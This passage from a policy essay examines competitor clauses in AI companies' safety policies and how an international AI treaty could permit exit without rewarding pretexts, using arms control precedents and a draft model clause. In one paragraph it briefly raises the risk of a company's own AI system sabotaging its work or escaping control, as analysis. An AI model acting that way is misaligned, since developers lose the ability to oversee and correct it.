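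The two companies also place the burden of proof differently. Under its clause, OpenAI must keep its safeguards unless it can confirm that a rival's are worse. Under its appendix, Anthropic need not delay unless it has good evidence that its rivals are far behind or careful. AI companies keep much of their work secret, so this evidence will often be missing, and OpenAI would then have to keep its safeguards while Anthropic could proceed.

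Both of Anthropic's commitments cover only "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Neither commitment would apply to a model that could help design a new biological weapon but did not speed up AI research this much. For that model, Anthropic promises at least its existing protections, whatever its rivals do. The July 2026 version narrowed the definition to exclude a model if overall AI progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be much slower without AI tools.

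Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. The July version keeps both commitments to delay and adds that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. This addition is a useful statement of intent, but no one could accuse the company of breaking it.

### Why Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic's main reason for tying its safety policy to competitors' conduct is a collective action problem. The danger to the world depends on what all AI developers do, so if one pauses while the others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace of development. The company that paused also loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

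Anthropic (2026) gave more practical reasons in its announcement. It had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not establish that the risk was high. Government action on AI safety had also been slow. Some safeguards that more powerful models would need might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably require government help.

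The old policy may also have discouraged candour. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the argument that a company has a reason not to declare a threshold crossed if doing so would trigger a costly pause. The new policy makes it easier to admit that a model is dangerous, but it does so by requiring less of the company afterwards.

Critics think Anthropic broke an important promise. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post defending the new version, called the move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive" and argued that if Anthropic had always meant to act only if others did, it could have said so. The post, whose writer had pushed for the change, had already said that every version warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But it conceded that readers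 could easily have got the impression of a firm promise to pause alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

The critics are right that the 2023 text did not allow rivals' models as an excuse. By 2025 the policy was already conditional, though only in a footnote about how it might change. It is more troubling that no rival had triggered the 2026 change. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen" but seemed likely enough to prepare for. Changing the rule openly was probably better than breaking it later under pressure. But rivals have little reason to rely on a commitment that a company can drop because it expects them to misbehave.

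### Other companies and outside checks

Google DeepMind also wrote, in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Meta's framework of the same month had a less direct link to competitors' conduct, through a test of whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. If a competitor had already released a model that could do the same harm, Meta could more easily conclude that its own model did not meet that test.

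Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have formally used a competitor clause to lower its safeguards. OpenAI has promised to announce any such change, so outsiders should hear of it, but they would find it harder to check OpenAI's reasons. Independent testers can try to get dangerous answers from a rival's public model, but they cannot see how well the rival protects the model from theft or monitors internal use. They know even less about models still in development.

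At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group advises senior executives, who make the final decision and are overseen by a board committee. Anthropic has stricter rules for decisions that rely heavily on the argument that rivals' systems are just as dangerous. It must publish an analysis of its competitors, which it may partly redact, and must get approval from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to represent the company's public mission. Outside experts may also review the analysis, and since April 2026 the trust has been able to require such a review. The experts can only comment, and rivals have no right to reply.

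### How loosening could spread

If several companies adopt such clauses, one company's loosening can become another's reason to loosen. Suppose three companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, each have a clause like OpenAI's and models that could help someone make a biological weapon. Each company receives 1,000 malicious requests a year and fails to block 10 of them, so 30 succeed in total. Cedar then breaks its own policy to save money and fails to block 200, which raises the total to 220.

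1. Birch confirms what Cedar has done and relaxes its own safeguards, so that 30 requests get through. The total rises by 9 per cent, to 240. Birch judges that this is not a meaningful increase, and it is still much stricter than Cedar.
2. Alder relaxes its safeguards by the same amount. The total rises by 8 per cent, to 260.
3. Birch now compares itself with a more dangerous world than before and relaxes its safeguards again.

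If each step adds no more than 10 per cent, about a dozen steps could bring Alder and Birch to 199 successful requests each, just below Cedar. Each step would look small compared with the one before, but together they would nearly triple the risk that Cedar had created, to a total of almost 600 successful requests. To prevent this, Alder and Birch would have to measure every change against the original 220 and count each other's changes as well as their own.

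OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the careless company at least sets a limit that Anthropic's 2025 footnote did not, since Alder and Birch could not become as lax as Cedar. The promise also prevents the least protective company from using the clause, so loosening can start only if some company breaks its policy or has none.

Honest mistakes could also start the process. Suppose that Cedar never changes and that Birch, which cannot see Alder's internal monitoring, believes Alder fails to block 30 requests when the true number is 10. Birch relaxes its safeguards until 20 get through, thinking it is still stricter than Alder. Alder then overestimates Birch's failures by the same factor, believes that 60 requests get through, and relaxes its own safeguards until 40 do. OpenAI's requirement of rigorous confirmation is meant to prevent this, but the company doing the confirming would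 save money if it found its rival careless.

If all three companies had Anthropic's current policy and highly capable models, Cedar's carelessness would immediately free both Alder and Birch from any commitment to delay, without the loosening having to spread step by step. The policy can also strengthen precautions. If Alder and Birch could both show strong precautions, Cedar would have to match them before going ahead. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of Anthropic's first, so companies do sometimes copy each other's caution. No one has documented a full chain of loosening in practice.

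### Whether one company's restraint matters

Defenders of competitor clauses reply that a company achieves little by holding back alone. If Cedar already lets 200 requests through a year, Alder prevents only 20 more by letting through 10 instead of 30. Alder may also lose customers to Cedar, which would leave it with less money for safety research and less influence on governments.

The strength of this reply depends on the kind of danger. Someone who wants help with a weapon can choose the least protected model. If Cedar's model is just as capable, people whom Alder turns away will go to Cedar, and Alder's safeguards may protect almost no one. But if the danger is that a company's own AI system sabotages the company's work or escapes its control, each company adds a separate risk, and Alder's precautions reduce the total danger by the same amount whatever Cedar does. The argument for loosening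 is therefore much stronger for safeguards against misuse than for safeguards against loss of control. OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's appendix do not distinguish between the two.

The argument about research and influence is harder to test. A company at the frontier can probably do safety research that a company further behind cannot. But it also speeds up the race by staying there, and it has a financial interest in concluding that it should continue. Anthropic itself thinks the best solution is for third parties to decide which developers must show that their systems are safe and whether their arguments are good enough, with governments applying similar standards across countries.

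## How an AI treaty could allow exit without rewarding pretexts

The table compares nine occasions on which governments used an exit term or claimed a right to stop complying.

| Case | Trigger | Who judged it | Proof required | Notice | Partial release? | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington treaty: Japan, 1934 | Unequal ratios (no ground needed) | Nobody | None | Two years | No | Nothing after 1936 |
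| 1930 London treaty, Article 21: Britain and Japan, 1936 | Security needs | The state seeking more tonnage | None, only reasons | None | Yes | Limits on other ships until they expired |
| 1936 London treaty, Article 25: Britain, France and the United States, 1938 | Japan's suspected battleships | Each party | An oversized ship, though Japan's silence sufficed | Three months | Yes | A higher tonnage limit, the gun limit and data exchange |
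| Landmine ban: five states, 2025 | Threat from Russia | Each departing state | None, only reasons | Six months | No | The ban for everyone else |
| NPT: North Korea, 2003 | American hostility | North Korea | None, only reasons | Three months; it gave one day | No | The treaty for everyone else |
| ABM Treaty: United States, 2001 | Missiles in other countries | United States | None, only reasons | Six months | No | Nothing |
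| INF Treaty: United States, 2019 | Russia's missile | United States | Material breach to suspend, none to withdraw | 60 days' warning to suspend, six months to withdraw | No | Nothing |
| New START: Russia, 2023 | War in Ukraine and alleged American breaches | Russia | Material breach or changed circumstances | One week | Yes | Numerical limits, without inspections |
| Iran deal: Britain, France and Germany, 2025 | Iran's enrichment | The three governments | None beyond their stated belief | 30 days | No | UN sanctions, though Russia and China deny it |

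Except for Japan in 1934, which needed no grounds, every government that acted decided for itself whether it had grounds to do so. Only the Iran deal provided for an outside opinion on a complaint, and that opinion was optional and non-binding. No agreement required anyone to establish the facts before it released a government from its obligations.

The cases differ most in how much of the treaty a single decision ended. Some limits stayed in force when governments took only a partial release, but every limit ended when one party left a two-party treaty. This comparison probably makes partial release look better than it is, because a government that settles for it usually still wants the rest of the treaty. The length of notice is a poor guide to motive. Japan gave two years' notice and an honest reason, while the United States gave the full six months in 2001 but stretched the meaning of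 "extraordinary events".

### Whether exit rights help or harm a treaty

*Exiting Treaties* (Helfer 2005) describes a tradeoff in drafting exit clauses. Governments will join more readily, and may accept deeper limits, if they can leave a treaty that turns out badly. But once the treaty is in force, easy exit tempts them to leave whenever compliance becomes inconvenient. It also discourages the others from spending heavily on compliance, since a partner may soon leave.

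Most treaties that allow withdrawal don't ask for a reason. Helfer found that arms control treaties are unusual in restricting withdrawal to particular circumstances, yet they let the departing state decide whether those circumstances exist. A government that wants to leave therefore has a reason to invent a justification, and no one else has the power to reject it.

*Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) examines the exit terms of 86 international agreements. Finke places his proposed four months at the 28th percentile of their notice periods, so roughly seven in ten were longer. The three months in the NPT and New START are therefore short by this standard. Nuclear negotiators had a reason to keep notice short, since a threatened government does not want to wait. Environmental negotiators worry more about states that benefit from a treaty without contributing. *How withdrawal provisions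 affect multilateral environmental agreement* (Peacock et al., 2020) describes a theory that withdrawal clauses partly offset this temptation, especially if they require long notice. The percentile reflects only what governments agreed to, so it cannot show which notice period works best.

A leading power and a rising one also bargain over exit terms. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* analyses how states use withdrawal clauses and fixed end dates to reach agreement with a rising state. If China will not accept second place permanently, it could make a credible way out one of its conditions for signing. The article also offers an explanation for why states with poor compliance records sometimes join agreements as often as states with good ones, a pattern that makes a signature weak evidence that a government intends to comply.

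The argument for an exit right is stronger for AI than for most subjects. An AI treaty without the United States or China would achieve little, and neither is likely to give up its right to respond if the other cheats. But compliance would also be unusually burdensome, because governments would have to move chips into monitored buildings, admit a rival's inspectors and stop valuable research. They would hesitate to do this if the rival could leave within weeks for any reason. An AI treaty therefore needs to allow exit but make it difficult.

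### Making an escape cost something

The political scientists Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner studied this problem in trade agreements in 2001. Governments sometimes face sudden pressure at home to protect an industry, and an agreement that never lets them do so may collapse. Rosendorff and Milner argued that an escape clause makes an agreement last longer if a government must accept an agreed penalty each time it uses the clause. Governments will use the clause constantly if the penalty is too small, but if it is so large that they never use the clause, a government under severe pressure will break the agreement instead.

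Suppose that release from treaty obligations is worth 10 to a government in a real emergency and 3 to one that finds compliance inconvenient. If a government loses 5 by using the clause, only the one with the emergency will use it. If the loss is 1, both will use it, and if it is 12, neither will.

This method works only if the honest government values its release more than the opportunist does. With advanced AI, the opposite may be true. If a state expected a few months of unrestricted training to give it lasting dominance, release might be worth 50 to it. A penalty of 5 would not deter that state, and raising it to 51 would keep every government with a real emergency bound by the treaty.

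Patell and Guest (2026) describe a similar difficulty in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which asks how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A promise is hard to believe if AI would later make the state that made it much stronger, because a penalty that looks large today might then look trivial (the power shift problem). The officials who make a promise may also change their minds or lose office (the type shift problem). Exit clauses face the type shift problem because a later government usually invokes them.

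According to Patell and Guest, a government's spending gives rivals little reassurance if the amount doesn't depend on what the government does later. An aggressive state would spend the money too, because it gains even more than a restrained one from keeping its rivals calm. They see more promise in a cost that the state recovers only if it behaves. This suggests that a government using a treaty's escape clause should put up a valuable deposit and get it back when it returns to compliance. A government that never meant to return would expect to lose its deposit, unlike a victim of cheating, which would expect to recover it.

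The deposit might still be too small to deter a state that expects to dominate the world. But Patell and Guest point out that real governments are uncertain whether AI can bring such dominance and who would achieve it. A deposit could change the decision of a government with these doubts.

### How often an alarm would be wrong

Making exit burdensome will not stop every state from leaving on a pretext, so the treaty also needs a way to test a state's grounds for being released from its obligations. Any monitoring system will sometimes flag an innocent state as a violator.

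Suppose that 5 per cent of rivals cheat in a given period, and that a monitor catches 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 10 per cent of the states that comply. Out of 1,000 rivals, 50 would cheat and 950 would comply. The monitor would flag 45 cheats and 95 compliant states, so only 45 of its 140 alarms, or about 32 per cent, would be correct. A government that suspended the treaty at every alarm would do so wrongly about two-thirds of the time.

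Now add a second monitor that is just as accurate but uses different evidence. Of the rivals already flagged, it flags about 40 of the 45 cheats and about 10 of the 95 compliers. When both monitors raise an alarm, they are right about 81 per cent of the time. The gain depends on how common cheating is:

| Rivals that cheat | One alarm is right | Two independent alarms are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 45% |
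| 5% | 32% | 81% |
| 20% | 69% | 95% |

The benefit of requiring two monitors to agree grows over time. A state that complied for ten periods would have a 65 per cent chance of at least one false alarm from a single monitor, but about a 10 per cent chance if both monitors had to raise the alarm in the same period.

A second alarm helps much less if the same cause can trigger false alarms in both monitors. For example, a data centre might draw unusual amounts of power while running permitted models, and both monitors might flag this as forbidden training. If half of the first monitor's false alarms had causes that always set off the second as well, a double alarm would be correct only about 44 per cent of the time. The second check should therefore use a different kind of evidence. An alarm based on power use, for instance, could be followed by an inspection of the chips.

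Requiring two alarms also has drawbacks. It would catch only 81 per cent of cheats, compared with 90 per cent for one alarm, and the second check would take time. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives a suspected state five days to answer a complaint. The state must then admit inspectors within 24 hours if the Executive Council calls for a challenge inspection. Even if the council agreed at once, the process could take about a week. By their figures, a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips would by then be more than halfway through a training run a hundred times larger than their cap.

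As a rough rule, waiting for the second check is worthwhile unless delaying or losing a justified suspension would do nearly twice as much harm as a mistaken one. After one alarm, there is a 68 per cent chance that the rival is innocent, and the second check would clear nine out of ten innocent rivals. Waiting therefore prevents a mistaken suspension about 61 per cent of the time, and delays or prevents a justified one about 32 per cent of the time.

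A week's delay would often pass that test, especially if the complaining state could use the time to clear space in its data centres and assemble its training data without exceeding the cap. If the alarm proved false, the state would have lost little and given its rival no reason to retaliate. But if the rival might complete a decisive training run within days, waiting could be the more dangerous choice.

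### Why one notice period cannot do two jobs

Arden and Brell, the invented neighbours with a missile treaty, might also sign an AI treaty with a compute cap and a single notice period. If Arden wants to leave to get ahead, Brell benefits from long notice, because Arden must keep to the cap while Brell negotiates, looks for allies or prepares to leave too. But if Brell is cheating, Arden needs short notice, because only Brell trains large models during each month that Arden waits.

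With twelve months' notice, Brell would have a year to prepare if Arden left opportunistically, but Brell could also cheat and gain a year's advantage while Arden waited to leave. With one month, Arden could respond quickly to cheating but could also abandon the treaty almost without warning. Six months would halve both the protection and the harm of a twelve-month period. No length solves the problem, because any time Brell gets to prepare for an opportunistic exit also delays Arden's response to cheating.

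Drafters can separate the two situations only by setting different exit rules for different causes. The United States did something similar in 2019, when it suspended the INF Treaty immediately, citing a Russian breach, and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. But it decided for itself that Russia had breached the treaty, and the suspension freed it from all of the treaty's limits.

### A fast track and a slow track

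An AI treaty could allow fast suspension when a party breaches it or a non-party makes a dangerous advance, and slow withdrawal for any other reason. Both of those events need a quick response, and outsiders can at least try to check whether they have happened. A government's changed view of its own security is less urgent, because the other parties are still keeping to the limits while it waits to leave.

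Investigators working quickly will make mistakes, so the fast track should release a state from its obligations only partly and temporarily. A proportionate release, like the one in the naval escalator clauses, would let a party match its rival without abandoning the whole treaty. A time limit would prevent one old violation from excusing years of unrestricted training.

These terms make a pretext less useful. On the fast track, a government must convince investigators, and even then it gains only as much freedom as its rival has taken. On the slow track, it can leave for any reason, but it must keep to the cap and admit inspectors throughout the notice period.

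The most serious objection is that matching a dangerous training run could double the danger. If Brell is close to building a superintelligence that nobody can control, a second such project in Arden makes things worse. A proportionate release suits a contest for military or economic advantage, where the balance between the rivals matters, much better than it suits a threat to everyone. An escalator clause would likewise be a poor fit for the landmine ban.

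A treaty could partly solve this problem by setting a ceiling that applies even during a suspension. If a rival cheated, the other parties could exceed the ordinary cap, but never go above, say, ten times that amount. If the rival exceeded the ceiling, they would have to rely on sanctions or on cutting off its chip supply. Nobody knows where the ceiling should be, and a government that feared superintelligence as much as Scher and colleagues do would probably want no fast track at all.

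### What a state cannot give back

In 2023 the United States could have undone its countermeasures under New START by sending a database and issuing visas. Reversing a suspension of an AI treaty would be much harder. A trained model is stored as a file of weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and anyone with access to the file can copy it. If Arden trained a large model during a suspension and later deleted it, inspectors who watched the deletion could not prove that no other copy existed.

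Brell would have the same difficulty if it cheated and then wanted to return to compliance. A state can prove it has destroyed a missile by cutting it up in front of inspectors, but it cannot prove in the same way that it has given up an AI model. Its rivals might therefore never agree that the breach was over.

The best available safeguard is to keep the weights in one place from the beginning. During a suspension, parties could train models only in monitored data centres, with strict limits on what could leave. Even this would require better security than exists now. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists the protection of model weights among about 400 research questions that need better answers.

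Research is even harder to reverse. A better training method may fit in a short paper, and the people who discovered it will remember it. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Inspectors would interview researchers, track their employment and work inside some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, so inspectors could watch many of the most important people. But they admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers might escape notice.

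A suspension should raise the cap on computing but leave the ban on research in place. If both states suspended the research ban for three months, neither could unlearn what it had discovered. The discoveries would also make the cap less effective, because a model trained within it could do more than before. Keeping the ban would, however, put a victim at a disadvantage if its rival was secretly improving its algorithms, because the victim could not lawfully do the same.

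The parties to an AI treaty would also find it difficult to judge how much warning they would have, because existing data centres can switch to forbidden training quickly. Inspectors might also miss permitted models doing forbidden research. Scher and colleagues expect it to be much harder to check what existing models are doing than to detect the training of a new one. Barnett and Scher list the time needed to build a data centre or reach a given AI capability as an open question. Until researchers can answer it, negotiators will have to set the deadlines partly by guesswork.

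### Further safeguards

Drafters could add other devices to the two tracks, and the arms control cases give some evidence about each.

Triggers named in advance worked well when everyone could observe them, as with the naval gun limit in 1937. They are of little use when they are vague, like the "general de-escalation" that Russia demanded before it would resume New START. An AI treaty could name as triggers a training run above the cap or a non-party's data centre of a certain size. Rivals might stay just below the stated figure, and better algorithms would gradually make it too high, so the parties would have to revise it regularly.

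Outside fact-finding would have helped most in the INF dispute, where the United States kept its flight data secret and Russia denied any violation. But a finding does not make governments agree about what to do next. The IAEA documented Iran's enrichment in detail, and Russia and China still rejected the return of UN sanctions. Outside experts should therefore decide only what happened, and the treaty should state in advance what follows. No party should be able to veto their finding the way the United States and China could veto challenge inspections under the draft by Scher and colleagues.

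There is a very strong case for continuing inspections throughout the notice period, because a departing state could otherwise use those months to break out secretly while the others waited. Inspections depend on the state letting inspectors in, and North Korea expelled them before it announced its exit. But expelling inspectors during the notice period would give the other states an early and public warning.

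Duties that continue after a state withdraws have a weaker record, as North Korea's conduct after 2006 shows. They work better when someone else can enforce them without the departing state's help. For example, a supplier could stop servicing chips that the state had promised to return. A duty to delete models or forget research would be almost useless because it would depend on the departing state's cooperation.

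The American departure from the Iran deal in 2018 shows the danger of letting a country leave without penalty. Wanting a reputation for keeping promises deters leaders somewhat, but Patell and Guest doubt that voters would punish them for breaking a promise to an adversary when doing so appeared to help their own country. They suggest stronger oversight by Congress to make aggression politically riskier. A treaty could similarly require each country's legislature to approve a notice of withdrawal. That would slow an American president considerably but would probably make little difference in China, so the rule would restrain the United States more.

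A material deposit would be more even-handed. Patell and Guest propose AI chips hosted in a third country as the deposit, an option Scher and colleagues also mention. The owner loses little as long as it complies, so the arrangement could continue indefinitely. Money in an ordinary account would work less well, because a state could wait until it got the money back and then break its promise.

Patell and Guest identify two other difficulties. A deposit large enough to deter an aggressive state might be too large for any government to accept, and a state with very powerful AI might take its chips back by force. The host could reduce the second danger by destroying the chips as soon as it saw an attack coming. No arms control treaty discussed here used such a deposit, so it is the least tested of the devices.

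The drafters could also leave out the right to withdraw, but the history of international organisations suggests that this would not keep a determined government in. Helfer notes that Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965 and the Soviet Union and its allies left the World Health Organization in the 1950s, although neither organisation's rules gave them a right to leave. They returned within a few years, and the organisations treated them as members who had temporarily stopped taking part. This fiction made it easier to return, but an AI treaty might not survive several years without one of its main parties. After similar departures from UNESCO, the United States successfully proposed adding a withdrawal clause to that organisation's constitution.

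A state with no lawful exit must either stay or break the treaty, and if it plans to break the treaty, it has a reason to do so secretly. A slow but lawful exit at least gives a state that wants to leave a reason to announce its plans.

### A model clause

An exit clause based on these arguments might read as follows in plain words. The figures are starting points for negotiation, because no case or calculation gives exact values.

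1. A party that suspects a breach, or a dangerous advance by a non-party, may complain to a standing panel of technical experts. While the panel investigates, the party may prepare to exceed the compute cap but may not exceed it.
2. The panel reports within ten days and decides by majority vote. It confirms a complaint only if two independent kinds of evidence support it. If the accused state refuses access, the panel may count the refusal as one of them, but it must gather the other itself.
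3. Once the panel confirms a complaint, every complying party may train models as large as the largest run it has confirmed. If the complaint concerns a non-party's new data centre, they may match the largest run the centre could complete in 90 days, starting on the day it can operate. No party may ever exceed ten times the cap.
4. Models trained during a suspension stay in monitored data centres. Inspections and the limits on research continue.
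5. A suspension ends after 90 days unless the panel confirms that the danger continues. The owners then stop using the new models, and inspectors seal them.
6. No party may rely on an event that it caused or helped to cause.
7. A party may withdraw for any reason on twelve months' notice. It must publish its reason and accept all limits and inspections until the last day. Any other party may give notice to leave on the same day.
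8. A departing state returns the AI chips it bought as a party or keeps them under inspection. It remains liable for earlier breaches, and inspectors keep its sealed models sealed.
9. Each party keeps a share of its AI chips in a third country and uses them remotely. It forfeits them if it exceeds the limits without permission or leaves without full notice. If it withdraws lawfully, it gets them back a year later.
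10. The parties give up any other right to suspend the treaty because of a breach or a change of circumstances.

Paragraph 10 is necessary because a party could otherwise bypass the panel by declaring a material breach and suspending everything at once.

The clause requires twelve months' notice of withdrawal, as Scher and colleagues propose, but does not require the departing state to disarm. Omitting that requirement makes the clause easier for a great power to accept but less effective at preventing superintelligence. Paragraph 3 lets the parties respond to an outsider without leaving the treaty, which answers most of Finke's objection to long notice.

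### How a state seeking a pretext would attack it

Suppose Arden wants to escape the cap without good reason. It could begin by filing repeated complaints against Brell and hoping for a mistake. If each of the panel's two checks wrongly flags an innocent state 10 per cent of the time, a single complaint has a 1 per cent chance of success. Scher and colleagues would allow up to 20 challenge inspections a year in one country, and 20 complaints would give Arden about an 18 per cent chance of a wrongful finding within a year. The clause should limit complaints to four a year, which would reduce this chance to about 4 per cent. However, the limit would also help a state that really was cheating if four investigations failed to catch it.

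Arden could raise the chance of a wrongful finding from 1 per cent to 10 per cent by choosing a military data centre that Brell would never open to foreigners. Brell's refusal would count as one kind of evidence, so a single error by the panel would be enough to produce the finding. Brell could protect itself by agreeing in advance to less intrusive checks for secret sites, such as measurements of power use and network traffic. Scher and colleagues propose different methods for sensitive facilities. If Brell would accept no checks at all, other states would have some reason for suspicion.

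If Arden were more patient, its companies could quietly help a friendly non-party build a large data centre, which Arden could then cite as a danger. Paragraph 6 forbids this, but the panel would have to trace the chips and the money through intermediaries. It could probably detect direct sales by checking manufacturers' records. It would have more trouble tracing engineers who had gone to work abroad or designs that Arden had passed on informally.

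The non-party trigger is weak even without such a trick, and it is where an exaggerated claim is most likely to succeed. The panel would have no right to enter a non-party's buildings, so it would have to rely on satellite images, purchases and electricity supplies. These could show that a data centre was large but might not show what it was for. The clause lets parties respond to what a centre could do, because waiting for proof of forbidden training might take too long. Arden could therefore claim that an ordinary commercial centre was a threat.

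If Arden obtained a suspension, it could train a large model and secretly copy the weights before inspectors sealed the official version. Limits on outgoing data would make copying slower and easier to notice, but a determined insider might find a way around them. Arden could then return to formal compliance while keeping a model that the treaty was meant to prevent. Because the ceiling in paragraph 3 limits how powerful that model could be, it matters more than the promise to seal the model.

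Arden could also leave honestly. The clause would let it give twelve months' notice, say that it wanted a stronger AI industry, and spend the year buying chips and building data centres for the day the cap ended. Brell would know the date and could leave on the same day, so the notice itself would give Arden no head start. But the two countries would then begin an open race, perhaps with better algorithms and far more chips than when they signed. Limits on how many chips each country could make or buy during the notice period would reduce the build-up, as long as inspectors could count the chips.

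Finally, Arden could ignore the procedure, call the panel biased and start training. It would forfeit its chips in the third country, and the other parties would know it had acted without a finding in its favour. They could cut off its supply of new chips and ask the panel to let them match its training run. The clause would not stop Arden if it believed a few months of unrestricted training outweighed these consequences.
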